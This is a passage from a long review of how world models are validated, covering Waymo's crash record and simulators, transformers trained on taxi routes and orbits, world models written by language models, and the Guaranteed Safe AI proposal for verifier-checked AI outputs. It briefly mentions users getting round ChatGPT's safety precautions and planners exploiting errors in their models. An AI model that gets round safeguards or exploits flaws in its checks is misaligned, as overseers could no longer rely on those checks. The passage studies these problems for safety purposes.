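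To handle changing conditions, they proposed dividing driving into many small sets, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own values and its own proof. These sets resemble the uncertainty sets of robust control. The car has to recognise which set it is in, so part of the validation problem moves to that recognition step. If the car mistakes ice for a wet road, it will rely on a proof that doesn't apply to ice.

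Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to validate it, because the car can have at least two independent systems for detecting any object. If each system makes a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, 90,000 hours without an error would support the 30,000-hour figure for each system. But dense fog or an object of an unfamiliar shape might cause both systems to fail at once, and testing each system alone would not show how often that happens.

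### Simulated miles

A simulator seems to offer a way around the mileage problem, since a company can run thousands of virtual cars at once and repeat the same tests after every software change. The company can also simulate crashes that nobody would stage on a road. Waymo reports that in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results provide evidence about deaths, which the miles driven so far cannot, but they depend on the simulation being realistic.

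The simplest check is to replay a recorded trip and compare the simulated sensor readings and movements with the real ones. The replay stops being realistic once the simulated car departs from the recording. If it brakes earlier than the real car did, the recorded vehicle behind will carry on and drive through it. Developers therefore add simulated road users who react, and they have to check those reactions too. Waymo's Open Sim Agents Challenge, a contest run since 2023, tests models that have learned from recordings how to simulate such road users. Each model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded scene. The score depends on how well the spread of speeds, distances and collisions across the 32 versions fits what happened.

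Some learned simulators now generate the sensor data as well. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Like other learned world models, it has no readable rules, so developers have to check it by comparing its output with recordings. But recordings contain very few serious crashes, so developers have little to compare against in the cases that matter most. Training driving software inside the simulator adds the risk that the software will learn to exploit the model's errors, as planners do.

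Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driver. Suppose a simulator has predicted one driving program's crash rate almost perfectly. A new program does something odd about once in 100 million cases that confuses people and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that oddity, and its accuracy on the first program would not reveal the omission.

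The example shows that a simulator validated for one driver may be wrong for another, just as the one-pole model of the 1982 plant was accurate only for weak feedback. For common situations, though, validating a simulator is still much less work than driving each release for hundreds of millions of miles. Developers can test tyre grip, sensor noise and ordinary human reactions separately, with far more data than they have on crashes, and reuse the results for every new release.

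For very rare crashes, however, the argument is strong. If a simulator leaves out a kind of fatal crash that happens once in 100 million real miles, 300 million simulated miles without a death would give an upper bound of one death per 100 million miles under the 3/n rule. Another ten billion would reduce that bound to about a thirtieth, but real cars would still have the missing crash at the same rate. Simulated miles are therefore useful only to the extent that the simulator is accurate, which developers must establish from real driving.

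Large fleets have made this easier. A company can publish a simulator's forecast of a new release's injury rate and compare it with what happens on the road, as hydrologists do in a post-audit. With about 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record, a twofold error in the overall rate would be obvious. The same check for fatal crashes will take much longer.

### Crash counts and proofs compared

The crash record now gives much stronger evidence than any proof does about whether a driverless fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do. It includes the effects of worn brakes, faulty sensors and confused pedestrians without anyone having to list them. There is no comparable record for a fleet known to rely on RSS. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye's test cars used it, but Teoh and colleagues report that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data.

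RSS also addresses only some of the crashes in the record. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. A guarantee that the cars never caused a crash might therefore have prevented only those ten. The fifth rule might have helped the cars avoid some of the others, but a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit by another driver.

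The proof is better than counting miles when the concern is a particular kind of crash and the car has not yet driven anywhere. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake on a test track, for many models and tyres, without driving 275 million miles. The formula then gives the gap that each result requires, and they can also see what would happen if a value were wrong. Validating this part of the model therefore takes far less work than testing the behaviour, so the equal-difficulty reading fails for it. The reading is much more plausible for the model as a whole, because a car can keep a perfect distance from every vehicle it has detected and still hit one it has failed to detect.

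Kalra and Paddock were right that a fleet of 100 cars could not demonstrate its safety by driving. Waymo got past that limit by carrying passengers while it collected the evidence. The decision to carry the first passengers therefore had to rest on evidence other than a crash record.

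## Networks that predict well from an incoherent model of the world

A crash record like Waymo's is evidence of how its software behaves on the kinds of streets where the cars have driven. It doesn't show what the software has learned about traffic, or whether that would hold somewhere new. Researchers have studied this problem in smaller networks, using worlds they know completely, such as a street map or the laws of planetary motion, so that they can compare what a network has learned with the truth.

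These networks are transformers, the type behind modern language models. Training adjusts a transformer's internal numbers so that it gives the true next symbol in a sequence a higher probability. Nobody supplies a map or any rules. But a network trained on taxi routes through a city, for example, can't memorize every possible route, and one good way to predict the next turn is to keep track of where the taxi is and which streets leave from there. A network that learns to do this contains an internal model that nobody wrote. Training may instead produce a collection of shortcuts that predict almost as well.

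### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides into routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each sequence gave the start and destination, then a compass direction for every intersection on the way. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes and another from 91 million random walks. A third, which learned from shortest routes with simulated traffic, had much the same weaknesses as the first.

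The networks did very well by ordinary standards. On pairs of places not in the training data, 96 to 99 percent of their routes used only real streets. Ninety-seven percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

The researchers then reconstructed the map that the random-walks network seemed to be following. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places and traced each route on a map that began with the real intersections but no streets. Their algorithm drew a real street wherever one matched the network's direction, and added a nonexistent street only when the directions required one. It also limited how long a street could be and how many could meet at one intersection. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct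 routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

They also tested the networks with detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen direction with a random legal one. The table shows how many routes remained valid to the end, with a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

| Share of directions replaced | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random walks |
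|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes average nearly 40 directions, so when one direction in a hundred changes, as in the second row, only about a third of routes should contain a detour. Failures rose by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

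The training data help explain this. A taxi on a shortest route never makes a wrong turn, so the first network had no examples of recovering from one. Random walks reach the same corner by many routes and leave it in many directions. Adaptive controllers also need varied data.

### Two routes to the same corner

Suppose two taxis bound for the same hotel reach the same corner, one from the north and the other from the east. Any continuation that is possible for one is possible for the other. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks treated such pairs alike. They generated continuations to which a network gave a reasonable probability after the first route, and checked whether it did the same after the second. The random-walks network was consistent for about half of the places tested, and the shortest-routes network for about a tenth. They also tested whether the networks distinguished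 between different places. The random-walks network did so almost perfectly, and the shortest-routes network did poorly.

These tests check several moves ahead because a test of one move at a time can be far too easy to pass. In a hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold a thousand. A program that picks columns at random and has no information about the board will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

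Language models of the time showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 solved every small seating puzzle it was given but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on the consistency test, which used pairs of clue lists that left the same seating arrangements possible. This result is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Was the map wrong, or was the taxi lost?

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walks network's internal activity and reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They looked for a pattern of activity corresponding to each intersection. From these patterns they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90 percent accuracy for 99.6 percent of intersections. They could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89 percent accuracy at intersections they had held back for testing.

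The network also uses these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the one for another intersection near the destination, the network usually chose the move that was right for the new position. So the map was mostly correct. But the patterns overlap, and when the signal for the current position weakens, the network can confuse it with another intersection and take a street that exists only there. This tended to happen late in long rides, with the destination still far away. The rides in the reconstruction test typically began 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in training.

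The finding also means that failing the same-corner test need not reflect confusion about the corner. In all 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed, the network had placed both taxis at the correct corner. The errors came from the difficulty of the whole ride. When the researchers strengthened the correct position signal throughout, the test score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

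This is a strong objection to the claim that the random-walks network had an incoherent map. The control with random errors does not refute it, because a taxi that has lost its place may make several related mistakes in a row. Some doubt about the objection remains, because strengthening the signal removed only part of the inconsistency. Vafa and colleagues also got similarly strange maps when they chose trips in the same way as in training, so unusually long trips may not explain everything.

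The objection doesn't hold for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 percent of intersections from the plain version and predict where a move led only 24 percent of the time. This network never reached its destination in their detour test, yet 99 percent of its routes on the ordinary test were valid, the same as for the random-walks network with the good map.

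Newer networks do better. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a network on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With three quarters of directions replaced, 85 percent of routes were valid, and the same-corner score was 0.65. When they also trained the network to predict its own next internal state, the figures rose to 95 percent and 0.71, and the reconstructed map had only scattered, mostly local errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports improvements on the harder shortest-routes data too, but with only one direction in a hundred replaced. The incoherent maps therefore resulted from particular data and training, and there is no reason to think all transformers must have them.

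### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early 17th century. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity, in which the force depends on mass and distance. The same law explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

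To find out what it had learned, they gave it a little training on a new task and observed how it generalized. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should find it easy to predict the force on a planet from a few examples. This one predicted forces badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

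F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A possible weakness of the test is that the force on a planet can't be worked out from positions alone, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two force values from each test orbit, so that it only had to account for the distance. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but it did no better. OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also mostly failed a small version of the test, but they were not told that the numbers were forces, and all three models are now old.

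A more basic reason for the failure is that predicting the orbits did not require Newton's law. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, so each orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict every position in the data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the network is set up. The original network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places, and had only partly learned their order. Liu's team supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added some noise during training to make the network more robust. When the input covered the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the network's internal activity almost perfectly, but the forces less well. With only the last two positions,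 which are enough for Newton's law but too few to fit an ellipse directly, the reverse was true.

The Keplerian network also made better predictions over long periods, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Anyone who judged the two networks by their forecasts would have picked the one without Newton's law. However, reading forces from a network is weaker evidence than the taxi interventions, because it does not show that the network uses those forces.

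### A theorem about capable agents

Some developers hope to avoid world models by training agents directly on tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that this is impossible for agents that meet a precise standard of capability. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent always knows which state it is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, written P, never changes.

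The agent takes a goal and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem states that anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate each P with an error of at most

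√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes sticks, and it can meet its goal in two ways. It can press a red button first and then have the door open on at most k of the next 20 pushes, or press a green button first and then have it open on more than k. The first button it presses shows which result is more likely. If it presses green for every k up to 6 and red from 7 upwards, the door opens on about 7 pushes in 20, or 35 percent. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete model of the environment without looking inside the agent.

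With δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, a probability of one half can be recovered to within 0.075, and reducing that error tenfold requires goals about a hundred times as long. Rare events are harder to estimate. If an accident happens once in a thousand times, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to about one in 175. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned how likely a rare accident is. An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

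Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The extended proof requires goals that refer to the true state of the world. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may not need to know the hidden states. A penalty for slowness might also break the result.

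The taxi networks don't contradict the theorem, because a network that can't finish a route after one wrong turn is far from being able to reach every multi-step goal. Recovering a model from an agent requires someone who can name the states, set thousands of artificial goals and trust that the agent is pursuing them. Even the 20-state environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and a real city has far too many states to list. The theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the recovered model, not that the agent plans with it.

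Using the method to check an agent is also a problem because the guarantee of accuracy assumes that the agent is already competent in the real world, which is what the check was supposed to establish. Richens and colleagues mention a variant that assumes only that the agent acts consistently with its own beliefs. The method then recovers those beliefs, right or wrong. This is more useful for checking an agent, but whoever does the check must still compare the beliefs with the world.

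### Checking a model that nobody wrote down

A learned system can depend on assumptions about the world as heavily as a proof depends on its model, although the relocation argument treats this dependence as a drawback of proofs. The shortest-routes network worked only if no taxi left its planned route, and this condition was unstated. Giving up the explicit model would not have removed the condition, but it would have made it harder to find.

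People have to extract such an assumption before they can check it, and the extraction can go wrong. Two teams studied the same random-walks network and disagreed about whether its map was sound. Both needed the real map of Manhattan to compare it with, and Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their orbit test works only if someone specifies a world model to test against. A written street map requires no extraction. An inspector can compare its 9,846 streets with the city one at a time and correct one without changing the others. The equal-difficulty reading therefore fails in this case, though a street map is among the easiest models to validate.

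However, someone who tests behaviour directly may not need to extract the network's world model. If a company sends its taxis only on ordinary routes and no street ever closes, it can ignore errors in the network's map. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 such routes without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in a thousand fail. A wrong model can be adequate for its context of use. Vafa and colleagues found that networks trained on the board game Othello often got the position of the pieces wrong but still recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

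It is hard to know where a network's tested range ends. An astronomer can see from Kepler's equations that they account for only one attracting body, and so won't use them alone for a spacecraft passing close to Jupiter. Ordinary tests of the shortest-routes network did not show how badly it performed after a wrong turn, and researchers discovered this only by forcing it to make one.

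## World models written by language models

Developers who want a readable world model can ask a language model to write one instead of extracting it from a network. Building a model by hand makes sense when many people will reuse it, as with the diabetes simulator. But an AI assistant in a hospital or office keeps encountering new situations, each with its own people and choices, and nobody has time to hand-build a model for every one.

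The result may be a table. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to a reception desk. Part of its world model might look like this:

| State | Robot's action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot holds parcel | Hand it over | Receptionist holds parcel | 0.95 |
| Robot holds parcel | Hand it over | Parcel on the floor | 0.05 |
| Robot holds parcel | Wait | Robot holds parcel | 1 |

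A full model also lists what the other people can do and what each of them can see. For larger worlds, the language model writes a program that calculates the entries as a planner needs them. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a program for a game, with separate functions for the legal moves, the state that follows a move, the rewards and what each player observes. The planner can then try thousands of moves without using the language model again, and people can read and test the program.

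The table above is well-formed, because the probabilities for each action add up to 1 and every action leads to a defined state. A computer can check this in a fraction of a second. A model also has to be faithful, meaning that it represents the actual situation. The table would still be well-formed if the real robot dropped half its parcels, or if a child were standing behind the desk. Proved software has the same problem, since a program that always returns an empty list could pass as a sorting program if the specification required only that the output be in order.

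### 410 models from five language models

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They gave five language models written descriptions of nine small games, eleven open-ended situations with scarce resources or conflicting interests, and fourteen situations that depend on local customs. Their main results cover 410 world models, all first attempts without repairs. The mechanical checks for well-formedness were passed by 134 of 135 models of the games, 104 of 135 models of the open-ended situations, and 125 of 140 models of the situations involving customs.

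For each game, the researchers had also written a reference model. They matched up the players, states and actions, since two equivalent models may use different names, and compared the first three moves. Coverage, C, is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision, P, is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. The agreement score combines them:

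2CP / (C + P)

If the reference has 10 transitions and the generated model has 40, of which 8 match, then C is 0.8, P is 0.2 and the score is 0.32.

The mean score was 0.366, and half the valid models scored below 0.18. Only 28 matched the reference exactly.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Agreement | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
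| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Every world model that Claude Opus 5 wrote passed the mechanical checks, but Claude Opus 5 also had the lowest agreement. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five language models, had the most exact matches. This suggests that the score partly measures how much detail a language model adds. To test the method, the researchers also scored ten simple world models that they had written by hand. Three scored only 0.68 to 0.78, which the researchers attribute to a difference in how finely the world models divided up the possibilities, so a low score doesn't prove that a world model is wrong.

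In game G6, however, some of the extra detail was wrong. G6 is a bidding game with two bid levels, and its description ruled out any others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with bids of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With two players, four bids each give 16 combinations instead of 4, and 4 of the 16 are ties. The model also had four "type" states, which in a bidding game usually represent something a player knows privately. It had 101 states in all, including 16 tie states, presumably one for each tied bid under each type. The model passed the mechanical checks, but its agreement with the reference was 0.04.

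When a generated model allows a bid that the real game forbids, the harm depends on who can make the bid. A planner may rely on it if its own side can make it, but if only the opponent can, the planner is just too cautious, because it prepares for a move that never comes. Djaffal and colleagues did not run a planner on the generated models, so nobody knows how often the differences would have led to a bad decision.

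The scores also varied between identical requests. The researchers asked each language model to model each game three times, and all three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 combinations. Average agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across games. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that the low-scoring games allow several reasonable models, but with nine games and one reference for each, it is hard to tell an ambiguous description from a mistake that all five language models share. They also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games, so the results may understate what these systems can do.

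### What the automated checks missed

In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models tended to leave things out rather than add extra ones. Their world models had only 21 to 38 percent of the structure the researchers expected. In ten of GPT-5.6 Sol's eleven valid world models, no player had a choice between actions, so a planner would have had nothing to decide.

The researchers also used an automated checklist of elements that each model should include and assumptions it should avoid. All 135 game models passed, including the one with the invented bids. So did 105 of the 107 situation models that ran and 133 of the 140 models for local customs. The researchers call these results preliminary because no human annotator has yet judged whether the models represent the situations well.

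The checklist also failed to detect an effect of naming a country. The researchers described each of the fourteen situations involving customs twice, once with the country's name and once without it. Naming the country changed the average checklist score by at most 0.019 for any language model. But it lowered structural agreement by 0.144 for Qwen, 0.061 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.021 for Claude Opus 5, and raised it by 0.010 for Llama. The researchers only estimated DeepSeek's figure.

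In one situation, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the researchers set this situation in "Crowded India", Llama wrote a world model with 8 states, in which the robot could get from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When they set it in "USA (Native American)", Llama wrote a chain of 16 states. A planner using the first model would find a much shorter route to punishing the manager.

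This evidence of bias is weak. The labels differed in more than the country, and there was only one attempt at each version. Qwen, which had the largest drop, also varied most between identical requests in the games, so part of the drop may be chance. Djaffal and colleagues plan to hide the labels and ask people which differences the situation justifies. Until then, they don't call any of the differences bias.

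### Testing a model against recorded play

When the real environment is available, developers can compare the generated model's predictions with records of what happened, so they don't need a reference model. A model that splits one state into five scores just as well if it predicts the same results. Each wrong prediction also gives the language model a specific error to fix.

In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that model 18 simulated tasks, ranging from classic control problems to controlling a humanoid robot. For most tasks they recorded ten episodes, five with random actions and five with better play. The model wrote each program from the task's documentation and revised it when its predictions were wrong. On tasks with a fixed list of actions, the programs reached 91 percent accuracy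 on the recordings. A planner using these programs scored 0.81, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the same planner in the real environment scores 1. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force at a joint, accuracy was only 40 percent and the planner scored 0.26.

Planning scores were lower than accuracy partly because the programs often predicted the ends of episodes incorrectly. Endings, especially successful ones, are rare in the recordings, so these errors hardly affect accuracy. But a planner needs correct predictions of success to choose actions that lead to it. In a simplified monster-fighting game, a program with 71 percent accuracy gave a planning score of only 0.31. After more rounds of repair, accuracy reached 100 percent and the planning score reached 1.0.

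Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for ten games from the rules and five recordings of play for each game. The programs were correct for the five games without hidden information, and planners that used them played about as well as planners with the real rules. Gin rummy was much harder because of its complicated scoring, and after 500 calls to Gemini, the program still got only about three quarters of the test transitions right. In a bargaining game, when the recordings never revealed the hidden information, the program could account for everything a player had seen in the five recordings but only 67 percent of what players saw in new games.

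A program can fit its recordings perfectly and still be wrong. In the simplest case, it just looks up each recorded move. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by accepting a repair to a program only if it improves predictions on recordings that the language model did not see. An agent that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76 percent of the time on average across seven text-based environments. A variant that reproduced the text of the observations more accurately led to worse decisions, because much of the wording was irrelevant to choosing the best action.

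### A rule that random play rarely reaches

The recordings also have to resemble the play that the planner will produce. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) left one rule out of the description of a small chess-like game. The missing rule gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive to the move limit. It decides only 2.5 percent of random games but about half the games between competent planners.

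The chance that the recordings miss the rule shrinks with every game. With 40 random games, it is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 36 percent. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a model from the incomplete description twenty times. Nine of the models passed the test with perfect accuracy, all in cases where the recordings happened to miss the rule. Planners using these nine models scored about 35 percent against a planner with the true rules, compared with 50 percent for evenly matched players.

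When the recordings did include the rule, none of the models passed, so the test detected the problem. But GPT-5.4 never worked out the missing rule, even from examples chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate the rules they are given and do not infer new ones. That conclusion is probably too general, because agents in other experiments have learned games without any description of the rules.

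About 180 random games would have reduced the chance of missing this rule to 1 percent. A rule that decides one random game in 10,000 would require about 46,000. Recording competent play takes fewer games. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed to defeat random testing, 2,000 random games did not expose an error, but replacing one of them with a game played by a competent planner did. That planner used the true rules, though, and developers modeling something other than a game may have no such player to record.

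### Agents that find their own mistakes

An agent can also collect the records itself. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a program to model its surroundings, plans with it, and revises it after a wrong prediction. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent had a working model after about 50 actions, while conventional reinforcement learning needed over a million. GPT-4, which wrote the programs, almost certainly knew Sokoban already, but it solved only 15 percent of basic levels when it chose the moves directly.

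If several programs fit the records, WorldCoder prefers one in which the agent can reach its goal. This deliberately encourages the optimism that leads planners to exploit errors in their models. Optimism is useful in a puzzle because the agent tries a plan based on the wrong program, fails, and corrects the program after wasting a few moves. A robot handling a complaint about a manager can't learn this way without harming someone.

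ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes a program to predict how each game behaves. The agent can run its plans through a runtime monitor, which stops a plan as soon as the game differs from the program's prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games.

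In a second paper, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov compared several versions of the agent. The version with tools for checking its program against every recorded move scored highest in every comparison, though sometimes by less than a point out of 100. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this version completed all 183 levels in fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. The same language model had matched the reference in only 8 of 27 attempts when Djaffal and colleagues gave it a description and no feedback. The two results are not directly comparable, because an agent can complete a game with an imperfect model, and GPT-5.6 Sol used its full reasoning in only one of the experiments. The public games may also have been in its training data.

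At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level even when Rodionov required only a written description of each game rather than a program. It took somewhat more actions than it did with a program, but used less than a third of the computing resources. A capable agent may therefore not need an explicit model to perform well, at least in puzzles where it can see the result of every move.

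### Whether people can check the models

There are no recordings to replay for the complaint about the manager. If the robot opens an inquiry, nobody will see what would have happened if it had dismissed the complaint. Over thousands of cases, an employer could check whether outcomes given a 30 percent probability in the models happen about 30 percent of the time. That would expose badly chosen probabilities, but someone would still have to read the models to notice that they leave out a person, or to check their predictions about an action that no robot ever took.

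World models written by language models cost very little to produce. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for all the experiments in the paper. But if a robot met 50 new situations a day and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each model, the reviews would take more than eight hours, so each robot would need a full-time reviewer.

Some errors would be easy to find. In a program, the invented bids in G6 would probably appear in a single line listing the allowed actions, and anyone with the description at hand could spot them. They would be harder to see in a table of 101 states. Omissions are harder still to find, because nothing in the model indicates that something is missing. A reviewer also can't tell from reading the model whether a robot drops 5 percent of its parcels or 10 percent.

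Djaffal and colleagues' plan for human annotation would save some of this work. Annotators would read only the description of a situation and list what a world model must, may and must not include. A language model would then check each world model for violations. The same list could be used for any number of models of that situation, which suits a benchmark but not a robot that constantly encounters new situations.

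Another option is to have several language models describe the same situation and to review only the points on which they differ, but the models in the study differed so much that a reviewer would still have to check nearly all the points. On the open-ended situations, average agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.15 to 0.67. The comparison would also miss anything that every model left out.

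The equal-difficulty reading of the relocation argument is therefore plausible for a world model that a robot uses once and can't test. A reviewer who understands the complaint well enough to notice what the model omits could usually judge the robot's proposed action directly, and in less time. Review is more realistic if models are reused. A hospital might have a hundred situations that recur every week. Its staff could spend days on the model for each, correct it using records of what happened, and have the robot choose among the reviewed models instead of writing new ones. The robot could still choose the wrong model, as a driverless car might if it mistook ice for a wet road.

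## The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

Under the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI, an AI system could act only after a separate program had checked its plans against an explicit world model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a serious fault. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. They want developers of dangerous systems to meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

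The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that an output meets the specification according to the model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. Suppose an AI system proposes a schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid. The verifier would check that no cable overloads under any pattern of demand that the model allows. The operators would use the schedule only if it passed, and nobody would need to understand how the AI system had arrived at it.

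Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if developers managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written |
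| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with AI, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

The Waymo World Model would be at Level 1. World models that language models write could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The proposal puts models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which is generous. Experts wrote the diabetes simulator and the groundwater models but did not derive them from the laws of physics, so by the table's definitions they belong no higher than Level 3.

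Level 5 covers very little, because a specification can hold in every possible world only if it doesn't depend on what the world does. Someone might prove at this level that a program never sends out a password, but not that nobody gets hurt, because any action hurts somebody in some possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing the levels within one system, with the strictest for parts such as sensors and weaker ones for social phenomena.

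### Accurate without being exact

Under the proposal, the model should, where feasible, be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the world can do, and possibly more. It does not have to predict exactly what will happen. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a move between its descriptions of those states. Every real course of events then has a counterpart in the model, so if the verifier proves that no course of events in the model leads to harm, none in the world does either.

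Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and takes one second and one metre to stop. The model assumes only that a nearby worker never moves faster than 2 metres per second, and doesn't predict where the worker will go. The two can therefore come at most 3 metres closer together while the robot is stopping. A robot that starts to brake as soon as a worker is 3 metres away will always stop before anyone touches it. The proof covers workers who stand still, walk away or turn round without warning.

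It does not cover workers who run. If the model allows speeds of up to 8 metres per second, the robot has to brake when a worker is within 9 metres, and in a busy warehouse it would spend most of the day waiting. If the model sets no speed limit, it is sound for every worker, but a worker could be anywhere a moment later, so no robot that moves near people can be proved safe with it. Model builders therefore have to allow everything that can happen without allowing so much that the proof becomes useless.

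Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish ordinary probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody has good grounds for choosing a probability. Where uncertainty about people is Knightian, the model would contain, roughly, a set of possible behaviours, much like an uncertainty set in robust control, and the verifier would have to check the specification against every behaviour in the set.

### Viruses, readers and the request for a demonstration

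Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, whose engineers formally verified software that helped it land on Mars. By one estimate, software and programming faults account for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other four fifths. Brian Cantwell Smith made much the same point in 1985, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" accepts it, since it offers guarantees only relative to a model.

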